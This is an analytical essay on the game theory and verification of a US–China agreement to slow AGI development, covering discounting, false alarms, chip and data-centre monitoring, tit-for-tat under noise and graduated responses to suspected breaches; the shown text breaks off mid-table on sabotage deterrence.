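AGI might end the game at a date no one knows in advance. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this case for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, two identical countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to reducing risk, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. The paper doesn't assign numbers to its variables, so the values below are only an illustration.

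| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Being first to AGI | 400 |
| Being second | 100 |
| Chance of being first for a country that restrains while the other accelerates | 0.25 |
| Cost to both countries if AGI arrives while either is accelerating | 10 |
| Return per round before AGI, both restraining | 3 |
| Return per round before AGI, both accelerating | 1 |
| Return per round before AGI, accelerating alone | 4 |
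| Return per round before AGI, restraining alone | 0 |

If the countries choose only once, the type of game depends on whether the head start from accelerating alone is worth more than the shared cost. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. Being first is worth 300 more than being second, so the head start is worth a quarter of 300, or 75. The shared cost here is less than 75, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost were above 75, the game would be a trust dilemma.

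In the repeated version, each round has a probability *p* of passing without AGI. If AGI doesn't arrive, the countries collect their interim returns, such as income from ordinary AI products, and choose again. If it does, the prizes are awarded and the game ends. The probability *p* plays the same role as δ. The expected number of further rounds without AGI is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is nine when *p* is 0.9 and one when it is 0.5.

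Abraham and colleagues first assume that each country fixes its pace until AGI arrives, so neither can respond if the other breaches the agreement. Without the threat of a response, restraint holds only if it gives each country a higher payoff than acceleration. In the example it fails at every value of *p*, because accelerating alone gives a higher payoff both before AGI and when it arrives.

Under a grim trigger, restraint holds when the left side of this inequality is larger:

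shared cost + [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (return when both restrain − return when both accelerate) > (1 − *p*) × (value of the head start) + *p* × (return when accelerating alone − return when both accelerate)

The left side is what a country loses by setting off a race, which makes a disaster possible and gives up the better interim returns in all later rounds. The right side is what the country gains in the round when it cheats, either a better chance at AGI or one round of higher income.

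| *p* | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 277 | 259 | restraint holds |
| 0.5 | 253 | 280 | restraint fails |

The switch comes just below *p* = 0.8. If a round is a year, these governments could sustain restraint while they put the chance of AGI within the next year at 10 percent, but not at 50 percent. As *p* approaches zero, the inequality reduces to the condition for a single choice, and only a shared cost above 75 would hold the countries back. The threat of retaliation therefore deters less as AGI gets closer, and restraint has to depend on fear of disaster instead.

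The result at high *p* depends on interim returns that are higher when both countries restrain than when both accelerate. But a race produces stronger AI models sooner, and stronger models bring in more revenue. If mutual acceleration brought higher returns before AGI, a longer wait would make restraint harder to sustain, which would reverse the model's main lesson. The baseline pace also eventually leads to AGI, so the model fits an agreement to slow down better than an agreement to stop.

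The oddest assumption is that accelerating changes which country gets AGI first but does not bring AGI any sooner, so *p* is the same whatever the countries do. Suppose instead that *p* is 0.9 while both restrain and falls to 0.5 once either accelerates. A country that breaks the agreement then has an even chance that AGI will arrive before the other can respond. Breaking the agreement is worth 280 and keeping it 277, so restraint fails even though AGI looked distant when the countries signed.

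Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that *p* may also change over time, and there is evidence that it is falling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's rate of progress had about doubled (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck was in sight. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

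After reading the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. As recently as August, the forecaster among them who expected it soonest had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

A falling *p* can undermine restraint before it gets low. If both governments could foresee the month when restraint would stop being in their interest, that month would act as a known last round. Neither would expect the other to hold back then, so neither would have reason to hold back the month before, and so on back to the present. Their uncertainty about the date gives some protection against this.

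### Gradual change or one decisive leap

How much *p* matters depends on whether AI will end the game. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that it probably won't. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he expects AI to improve in many small steps, and he thinks the gains will come at different times in different fields. Some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, are so complex that greater intelligence may not bring proportionate gains. Even a breakthrough would take years to turn into power, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make products.

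If he is right, the monthly chance that the game continues stays close to 1, and δ depends almost entirely on patience. With δ at 0.99 a month, the basic condition holds even if cheating goes undetected for about nine years. A head start would shorten that period considerably, but the injured side could still respond.

Hendrycks and colleagues take the opposite view, comparing a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If they are right, the chance that the game continues falls as superintelligence gets closer, and a secret breach brings it closer. A δ of 0.95 today would be a poor guide to δ next year. If a cheating country could reach superintelligence before anyone noticed, the threatened retaliation would never come and patience would be irrelevant.

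Some recent evidence favours Mazarr. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than those at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. However, an AI that fails at long projects can still speed up the researchers who run them, and METR thinks this is happening at Anthropic. Neither finding tests Mazarr's most important claim, that turning a research lead into power takes years. It seems safest to treat δ as fairly high now and likely to fall, though nobody can yet estimate by how much.

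Governments will act on their own estimate of δ. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual, but concedes that a single clear threshold could change this. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 warned of an intelligence explosion, which suggests that the gradual view may already have lost some support in Beijing.

Mazarr's own proposal would raise δ without limiting AI development. Each country would promise not to attack the other's AI projects, and would disperse and harden its own so that it could still respond after a rival's breakthrough. This might make the game last longer. But he also wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind, and China could easily mistake that investment for racing.

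### A long future makes terms harder to settle

Although a high δ supports restraint, Fearon argues that governments that expect to deal with each other for decades may find it harder to agree. Two states have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and each will prefer different terms. A compute cap set at today's level, for instance, would preserve an American lead, while a cap that left room to catch up would suit China. The longer the agreement will last, the more the better terms are worth, and the more reason each side has to hold out for them.

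In Fearon's model, two states each wait for the other to give in, and both lose from having no deal in the meantime. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 1 more a year than the worse one, and each side loses 5 a year without a deal. The average wait in the slowest equilibrium is one year if leaders discount the future at 10 percent a year, and ten years if they discount it at 1 percent.

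Fearon thinks this helps explain the early Cold War. Game theorists had puzzled over why two patient superpowers did not end a costly arms race. In June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He preferred to keep paying for the race and wait for better terms. An American official who expects chip controls to weaken China could reason the same way today.

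The model allows only two possible deals, and Fearon admits that bargaining theory gives no clear prediction when states can offer any compromise in between. His historical evidence consists of broad comparisons. It is easier to apply his related point that states have no reason to bargain seriously if they do not believe they could enforce an agreement, and may sign something vague for political effect. The undefined "minimum guardrails" of Shenzhen fit this description, but they would also fit the early stage of a serious negotiation.

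Fearon's model also implies that states settle sooner when they expect an agreement to be shorter. A two-year renewable compute cap would give Washington and Beijing less reason to hold out for better terms than a permanent cap would. Both would have to believe that renewal was a real possibility, because if the cap were certain to end on a fixed date, the prospect of losing future cooperation would not deter cheating in the final period.

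## Restraint when cheating may go unseen

A grim trigger works smoothly if countries detect every breach after a known delay and never accuse an innocent country. In practice, an intelligence agency may miss a hidden data centre for years or mistake an ordinary one for a secret AI project.

### How false alarms weaken the threat

Suppose the United States and China play the monthly game with T = 4, C = 3 and R = 1, and the United States monitors China. Each month, the monitors accuse China with probability β if it cheats and α if it complies. Any accusation starts a permanent race.

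Let V be the value to China of a working agreement, and let P be the value of racing forever, which is R/(1 − δ). If China complies, it gets C this month. Next month it faces a race with probability α and a working agreement otherwise:

V = C + δ[(1 − α)V + αP]

Racing forever brings R now and P again from next month, so P = R + δP. Subtracting this from the line above and rearranging gives what China would lose if a race began:

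V − P = (C − R)/(1 − δ(1 − α))

Cheating for one month gains China T − C and raises the chance of an accusation from α to β. The race would start a month later, so its cost carries a discount of δ. China complies if:

T − C ≤ δ(β − α)(C − R)/(1 − δ(1 − α))

China faces the same choice every month, so if cheating for one month does not leave it better off overall, cheating for longer does not either. The table shows the results for δ = 0.95 and β = 0.30, with a gain from cheating of 1 in every row.

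| α | Loss if a race starts | Expected cost of cheating | Does restraint hold? | Lowest β that would deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 29.0 | 7.7 | yes | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 13.8 | 2.6 | yes | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 8.3 | 0.8 | no | 0.33 |

Restraint fails once the false-alarm rate α passes about 0.18. False alarms narrow the gap between how often the monitors accuse a cheating country and how often they accuse an innocent one. They also make the agreement less worth protecting, because it will probably end soon anyway.

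When false alarms are rare, even a low β can deter cheating. At α = 0.02, a 6 percent chance of catching a cheat each month would be enough, although monitors would miss about half of all year-long breaches. Missing that many is tolerable if cheating only ever earns one extra point a month, as the formula assumes, but not if a year of secret work could produce a decisive advantage.

For AI, the chance of detection therefore has to be high within the response window, the time from the start of a secret breach until a response no longer helps. With β at 0.30, the chance is 88 percent over six months but only 66 percent over three. For comparison, the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban aims to detect one-kiloton explosions at least 90 percent of the time, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025).

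Even a sound agreement eventually ends by mistake. It lasts 1/α months on average, which is 50 months at α = 0.02. China would also monitor the United States, and if its errors were equally common and independent, the average would fall to about 25 months.

### Punishments that end

Cooperation can survive mistaken suspicions of cheating if punishments are temporary. Green and Porter (1984) showed this for cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Cartel members restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output, so when the price drops it cannot tell whether a rival has cheated or demand has fallen. In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time and then go back to restricting output.

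In one example, the price drops below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks, and each drop sets off a ten-week price war as punishment. The cartel then has about 40 weeks of high prices between price wars. Porter had estimated similar figures for American rail freight in the 1880s. These price wars held the cartel together, though an outsider might take them as a sign that it kept collapsing.

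For the AI game, let each race last *N* months, after which both countries return to restraint. The condition becomes:

T − C ≤ δ(β − α)(1 − δ^N)(C − R)/(1 − δ + δα(1 − δ^N))

As *N* grows, δ^N shrinks towards zero and the condition approaches the one for a permanent race. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.30, a two-month race barely deters cheating, and a three-month race leaves some margin. With a three-month race, the agreement is worth 57.9 to each country, compared with 49.0 with a permanent race and 60 if there were no false alarms. When the signal is very poor, at α = 0.20, even a permanent race fails to deter cheating, so a shorter one fails too.

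In Green and Porter's equilibrium, every price war punishes firms that haven't cheated. No firm has a reason to cheat, and they all know that a low price means weak demand. They still have to start the price war, because cheating would become worthwhile if low prices had no consequences. The same applies to an AI agreement. If Washington dismissed every accusation on the grounds that Beijing had no reason to cheat, Beijing would soon have a reason to cheat. A president would probably struggle to explain to the public why the United States should retaliate when it believes China has not cheated.

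The remedy also suits AI less well than railways. Green and Porter assume that conditions stay the same from one period to the next, so a price war has no lasting effect on them. Three months of racing would leave both countries with better AI. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found, they would grow by almost 80 percent in that time. A few false alarms could use up much of what the agreement was meant to preserve, which is a reason to look for milder responses than a full race.

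### When only one side has the evidence

A market price works as a trigger because every firm sees the same number. Green and Porter treat this as essential, since the firms must all know whether they are cooperating or punishing. But evidence of a secret AI project would often be private. Suppose an American agent in a Chinese laboratory reports a banned training run. Washington cannot publish the report without exposing the agent. If Washington starts racing without an explanation, Beijing sees an American breach and retaliates, and the two sides no longer agree on who is punishing whom or when to stop. Beijing would also have to consider whether Washington had invented the report as an excuse to race.

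A state that reveals evidence of cheating may lose its ability to detect future cheating. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied this "disclosure dilemma", and Coe and Vaynman (2019) later connected their work to it in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

One way around the problem is a challenge inspection, in which one side names a suspicious site and inspectors visit it at short notice. Both governments see what the inspectors find, so the accuser can keep its source secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls these inspections critical because secret projects may be hard to detect even with national intelligence. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already demand such inspections, and the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one (Scher,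 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Governments may be reluctant to make an accusation that an inspection could disprove.

### What monitors can see

Only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, so both countries could begin by counting the chips. Without the other side's cooperation, the count is rough. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates of China's total, both about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but expresses confidence in them only to within an order of magnitude.

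Under an agreement, investigators could count chips more accurately by tracing them through their makers' sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the plan, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. They calculate that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. If China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 percent would be 42,000.

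**Data centres and power.** Most AI chips are in giant data centres, which are hard to hide because they need about as much electricity as a power plant produces (Astral Codex Ten). Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend monitoring both data centres and chips. They expect tracking chips to be more reliable, partly because several sites can train a model together and secret sites may be difficult to detect. Power use is also ambiguous evidence, because a data centre serving an existing model to millions of users may look much like one training a new model, especially if its operator wants it to.

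**Staff.** Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI development. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that intelligence agencies watch these researchers for changes in behaviour that suggest secret work. But a researcher who stops publishing may have moved to a permitted military project or to a company that keeps its methods secret.

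### What they would probably miss

Much of the progress in AI comes from better algorithms, which can take very little equipment to develop. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Eight is more than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

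AI agents make research still harder to detect because they are easy to copy and do not change jobs or talk to friends. Scher argues that a secret project needs both experts and chips until AI can do the research by itself, and only chips after that. Watching researchers would then reveal much less.

The 42,000 hidden chips in the example could run more than 5,000 eight-chip experiments at once, so the estimate of a safe decade seems optimistic. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a large cluster to test its ideas. Inspectors who reviewed all training on known large clusters could look for methods with no known origin. This would make secret discoveries harder to use but would not prevent them. A cap on large training runs is therefore much easier to verify than a ban on automated AI research.

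No one seems to have published an estimate of the monthly chance of finding a secret AI project. The values of α and β used here only show how the two interact.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
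|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | chips record their own activity for confidential checks | unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | devices that both sides have vetted copy data passing between chips | the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
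| Whistleblowers | staff report breaches through protected channels | depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | inspectors question staff | depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect states could evade the other three until researchers make substantial progress on them. Scher also considers whistleblowers and intelligence the best ways to find secret projects, and suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. The best evidence about hidden sites is therefore likely to be private, while the evidence both sides can check will mostly come from sites they already know about.

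More layers raise β, but they also raise α if an alarm from any one layer can trigger retaliation. Suppose each of the six layers has a 0.10 probability of detecting a breach each month and a 0.01 probability of giving a false alarm, and that their errors are independent.

| What triggers retaliation | β | α | Average time to a false alarm | Chance of catching a breach within six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
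| an alarm from any layer | 0.47 | 0.059 | 17 months | 98% |
| alarms from two layers in the same month | 0.11 | 0.0015 | 57 years | 52% |

Both rules satisfy the condition for restraint at δ = 0.95. Waiting for a second alarm makes the agreement far more durable, but it lets almost half of breaches continue for more than six months. It is the better rule only if the response window is long. Real layers would also share some of their errors, because analysts who already suspect a country tend to read every piece of evidence the same way.

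### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman explain why a country that is keeping an agreement often refuses inspectors, even though they could clear it of suspicion. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that the country is complying, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage and prefers using it to keeping the agreement. They call these the transparency and security requirements, and a deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both.

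If monitoring revealed only whether a country was complying, their model implies that a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see a breach at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. For AI, this reasoning leaves out the time a country would need to restart work it had paused.

In the α–β model, β must be high enough to deter cheating but low enough to protect secrets. Lowering α from 0.10 to 0.02 cuts the minimum β from 0.18 to 0.06, so judging existing evidence better can make an agreement possible without further access. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model but acknowledge that false alarms would make deals harder to sustain.

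The main example, Iraq, was a disastrous false alarm. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The office hid weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them because Iraq was known to be good at concealment. Compliance and cheating looked almost the same to them, and the United States invaded in 2003.

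Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build in plain view, so spies and newspapers could count them. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so verifying a limit on aircraft would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen.

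These cases show that governments worried about exposing secrets. They are weaker evidence that this worry, rather than domestic politics or hope of winning the race, prevented wider agreements.

Businesses, spies and armed forces can all use the same chips, so AI data centres resemble aircraft factories more than battleships. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to an agreement on large training runs. Monitors could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how its best laboratories train their models. A list of data centres would also give rivals a list of targets, which matters if they threaten to sabotage each other's projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

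Inspections would expose the United States and China to different losses. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections harm a closed state more because less about it is already public, and China is such a state. American companies, if they are ahead, have more valuable methods to lose.

Daley warns that better AI could make the problem worse. Records that seem harmless today might reveal much more to a future system, so the inspected country has reason to hand over less. Its rival then becomes more suspicious and asks for more. Something similar happened in the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. That year's treaty left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspections. Rival states have never tried to monitor each other's AI, so we can only guess whether the same pattern would follow.

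### Checking compliance without seeing the secrets

Engineers are trying to find ways to prove compliance without revealing anything else. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provides a simple precedent. At one Soviet factory, a sensor was to show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit the data entering and leaving a data centre. Network taps on every wire to the outside world compute a hash of all the data that pass. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. An auditor can later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them for compliance. The operator cannot substitute harmless data because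 the hash would no longer match.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds a check on what the chips were doing. The secure facility repeats a random sample of the recorded computations and compares the results. The sample can be small. If 1 percent of the recorded work were false, and every false record failed the test, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But honest computations do not always give identical results when repeated, so the test has to allow for small differences to avoid false alarms.

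Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to verification, but time may be. According to Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent as much as the data centre itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that AI in weapons would raise severe political difficulties. Plan A estimates a wait of one to two years for its monitoring technology.

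None of this helps with a data centre that the other side does not know about. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the designer of a similar system accepts that hidden sites are a very important problem and says the solutions are more political than technical. Looking for hidden sites could mean entering military bases, where inspections would put the most secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman point out that the nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. An AI agreement might have to leave a similar gap, and each government would have to judge how much its rival could achieve with any chips hidden on its bases.

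## Answering suspected breaches in proportion

Tit for tat is the best-known response milder than a permanent race. It starts with restraint and then copies the other side's last move. It became famous through two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Fourteen programs entered the first and 63 entered the second. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. Axelrod thought it did well because it never defects first, punishes and forgives at once, and is easy for opponents to understand.

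Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the contest 25,000 times with the surviving code, and tit for tat won 63 percent of the reruns. The competition suited tit for tat because many entrants knew that it had won the first tournament and wrote programs that would cooperate with it.

### How one mistake echoes

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments always had accurate information about each other's moves. Suppose the United States and China both play tit for tat, and in month 1 American monitors mistake an ordinary Chinese data centre for a secret AI project.

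| Month | United States | China | Payoffs (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | restrains, but thinks China is racing | restrains | 3, 3 |
| 2 | races in response | restrains | 4, 0 |
| 3 | restrains, because China restrained in month 2 | races in response | 0, 4 |
| 4 | races in response | restrains | 4, 0 |
| 5 | restrains | races in response | 0, 4 |

While this pattern lasts, each side averages 2 a month instead of 3, and each thinks it is only answering the other. The pattern continues until someone makes another mistake, which may restore peace or make things worse. In one example from the documentation for Axelrod-Python, a software library for such tournaments, two tit-for-tat players go from alternating retaliation to constant mutual defection. Over a long enough game, two such players average 2 however rare their mistakes are, which is no better than if each had tossed a coin every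 month.

When Knight and colleagues gave each move in the second tournament a 1 percent chance of flipping, the average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 percent and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. One program that finished above it was a more elaborate version of tit for tat, with a rule for escaping alternating retaliation. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the test is a little unfair, because the entrants had no reason to prepare for errors.

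Grim trigger performs even worse. Axelrod (2000) writes in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that it seems like a good idea but isn't, because its endless punishment also hurts the punisher. He also points out that one "move" in an arms race lasts as long as a country needs to notice a change and respond. If that takes a year, the five moves in the table would take five years.

### Generosity, contrition and patience

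**Generosity** means letting some apparent breaches pass. If each side ignores one in three at random, a false alarm leads to an average of two acts of retaliation before one side lets a breach pass. Cheating would still leave a country worse off. A country that raced every month would get 4 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 2, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. It would be better off racing only if the other side ignored more than two in three breaches.

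Missing a breach has the same effect as generously forgiving it. With the 30 percent monthly chance of detection used earlier, the United States would miss 70 percent of Chinese breaches, which is over the limit even if it never forgave one deliberately. One month of retaliation would therefore be too short to deter cheating.

**Contrition** means accepting punishment for one's own mistake without hitting back. In the table, the United States would recognise in month 3 that its retaliation had been unjustified, accept China's response and show restraint in month 4, which would end the quarrel. This works only if the United States learns that it misread the data centre. Otherwise it sees China's response as a second offence. An inspection that both sides trust would therefore help to end a quarrel as well as to detect cheating.

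Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested both repairs by adding random errors to the second tournament. Generous tit for tat did very well against players who had not adapted to errors. Contrite tit for tat did even better against players who had, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. A third strategy, Pavlov, which changes its choice whenever the last payoff was low, was not robust. Against a constant racer, for example, it returns to restraint every other month. The errors in this study affected what players did rather than what they saw. This favours contrition, since players can more easily tell when they have slipped than when they have misread the other side.

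**Tolerance of a first offence** means responding only to two apparent breaches in a row. With a 2 percent monthly chance of a false alarm, two in a row would occur only about once in 210 years. However, a continuous breach would last 14 months on average before it set off two alarms in a row, compared with about three months for a single alarm. A cheat who understood the rule could also breach every other month and, even with perfect detection, get an average payoff of 3.5 without ever being punished.

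### How people respond to errors

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people handle the same problem. They had 384 volunteers at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, a pair had a seven in eight chance of playing another round together. A computer reversed some of the players' choices at random. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice, but could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. The next table shows the results when cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost the player.

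| Chance that a choice is reversed | Cooperation in all rounds | Kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A moderate error rate did not reduce cooperation, apparently because people allowed for errors. Many said afterwards that they had attributed a partner's first defection to chance. Cooperation fell at the higher error rate, and it fell further when cooperating brought smaller benefits. Players cooperated in 32 percent of rounds when the benefit to the partner was only 1.5 times the cost, a version in which no cooperative strategy was an equilibrium.

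Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, nearly all the common strategies that tolerated a first defection earned within 1 percent of the best strategy in use. When the benefits of cooperation were largest and the error rate was higher, an estimated 23 percent of players still always defected, although this earned 29 percent less than the best strategy. Fudenberg and colleagues think these players never cooperated enough to learn that cooperating earned more. FORRT's replication database entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, records that a 2016 project successfully replicated the study.

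Hardly any players exploited this patience by alternating between cooperation and defection. That is encouraging, but they took only 1.3 seconds on average to decide and earned about $22. A government with months to plan and far more to gain would be more likely to notice this strategy.

### When states misread each other

Governments also have to work out what a response means. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke describe tacit bargaining, in which a state tries to change another's policy through its own actions rather than through statements, seeking a result that needs some voluntary cooperation from both. Washington would be bargaining tacitly if it answered a suspected breach by allowing one large training run and then no more.

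Beijing might not understand the message. Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, examine how well tacit bargaining, negotiation and unilateral action can slow an arms race when states face several kinds of uncertainty. A rival may misrepresent its intentions, intelligence may be poor, and a state may misinterpret what it sees or fail to control its own people. The last problem matters a great deal for AI because private companies do most of the training. If a Chinese company broke a compute cap without telling Beijing, Washington could easily mistake this for a government decision. Beijing could make the same mistake about an American company.

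A response is easier to understand if the responding government explains which breach it is answering, how long the response will last and what would end it. It also helps to start with a step that lets the other government investigate its own companies.

### A ladder of responses

An AI agreement could set out five steps in advance. The speeds below are rough guesses, since no such agreement exists.

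| Step | Cost to the responder | Speed | Can the responder undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | very little, though the question may reveal what its spies know | days | yes |
| Demand for access | embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and probably a matching demand | weeks | mostly, but inspectors cannot forget what they learned |
| Matched suspension of one obligation | whatever that obligation was protecting | days to weeks | yes, if it chooses the obligation well |
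| Matched resumption of training | money, chips and some of the safety that restraint provided | months | only partly, because the new models and methods remain |
| Full exit | all future benefits of the agreement | days to announce, months to take effect | hardly, because both sides would have to negotiate again |

The early steps allow a government to act while it is still unsure. Suppose Washington puts the chance that China is cheating at 5 percent, and its monitors raise an alarm in 30 percent of months if China cheats and 2 percent if it does not. After one alarm, the chance of cheating rises to 44 percent, which justifies a query or an inspection but hardly a return to racing. A second alarm the next month would raise it to 92 percent, which could justify a suspension. The 92 percent figure assumes that the two alarms are independent. If both came from the same unreliable informant,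 the second would add little evidence.

A refusal to answer is further evidence of a breach, but not proof, as the Iraqi case showed. If one side refuses an inspection, the other could therefore propose an alternative, such as a visit by inspectors from a third country, before resorting to suspension.

Temporarily raising the compute cap would be a safer response to a suspected breach than suspending inspections, though suspending inspections would be an obvious choice. Both sides could see the increase and reverse it, whereas without inspections the other side would lose its evidence of compliance just when it most needed reassurance. Governments can rely on milder responses for a long time. The United States pressed Moscow for years over a radar that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without leaving the treaty.

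### Too late or too large

A proportionate response works well if the breach does harm slowly. At a 30 percent monthly chance of detection, the first alarm comes after a little over three months on average. If the query then took two weeks and the inspection and suspension a month each, the injured side would resume training almost six months after the breach began, and would need more months to produce a new model. If it had to respond within three months to catch up, it would already be too late.

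A small breach can also bring a lasting gain. Suppose that China races for one month and then returns to restraint. It gains 1 point that month and loses 3 points to American retaliation the month after, or 2.85 at a monthly discount factor of 0.95. The breach leaves China worse off. But if the secret work also gave China a lead worth 0.1 points in every later month, that lead would be worth 1.9 points today. The total gain would be 2.9 points, and one month of retaliation would no longer be enough to deter the breach.

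The response therefore has to match what the cheat gained rather than how long the cheating lasted. The injured side could continue training until it had caught up, or the cheat could give up the model and let inspectors confirm that it had done so. Neither remedy is complete, because the cheat's researchers would still remember the methods they had discovered. For serious breaches, an agreement could also allow the injured side to skip steps or take several at once. This would save time, but false alarms would do more damage. Catching up also depends on how quickly a country can restart work it has paused.

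The opposite approach is to threaten full exit for any breach. At the same discount factor, permanent restraint is worth 60 points to each side and permanent racing is worth 20. The United States would be threatening to give up 40 points over a breach that may have reduced its payoff by 3. Carrying out the threat makes sense if China is certain to race afterwards too. But both sides would gain by overlooking the breach and returning to restraint, and China could cheat expecting Washington to realize this. The threat is more believable for a breach that could soon bring a decisive advantage, because the agreement would then have little future left to protect.

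### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is another way to deter a breach. The best argument for it is that it keeps the cheat from gaining anything, whereas tit for tat punishes the cheat afterwards, perhaps too late. It also requires no trust, since a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival kept control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that such threats would slow both countries down, while each country in a race tries to slow only its opponent.

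Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the country ahead. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China sabotages American projects enough to delay them by at least six months | 60% |
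| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

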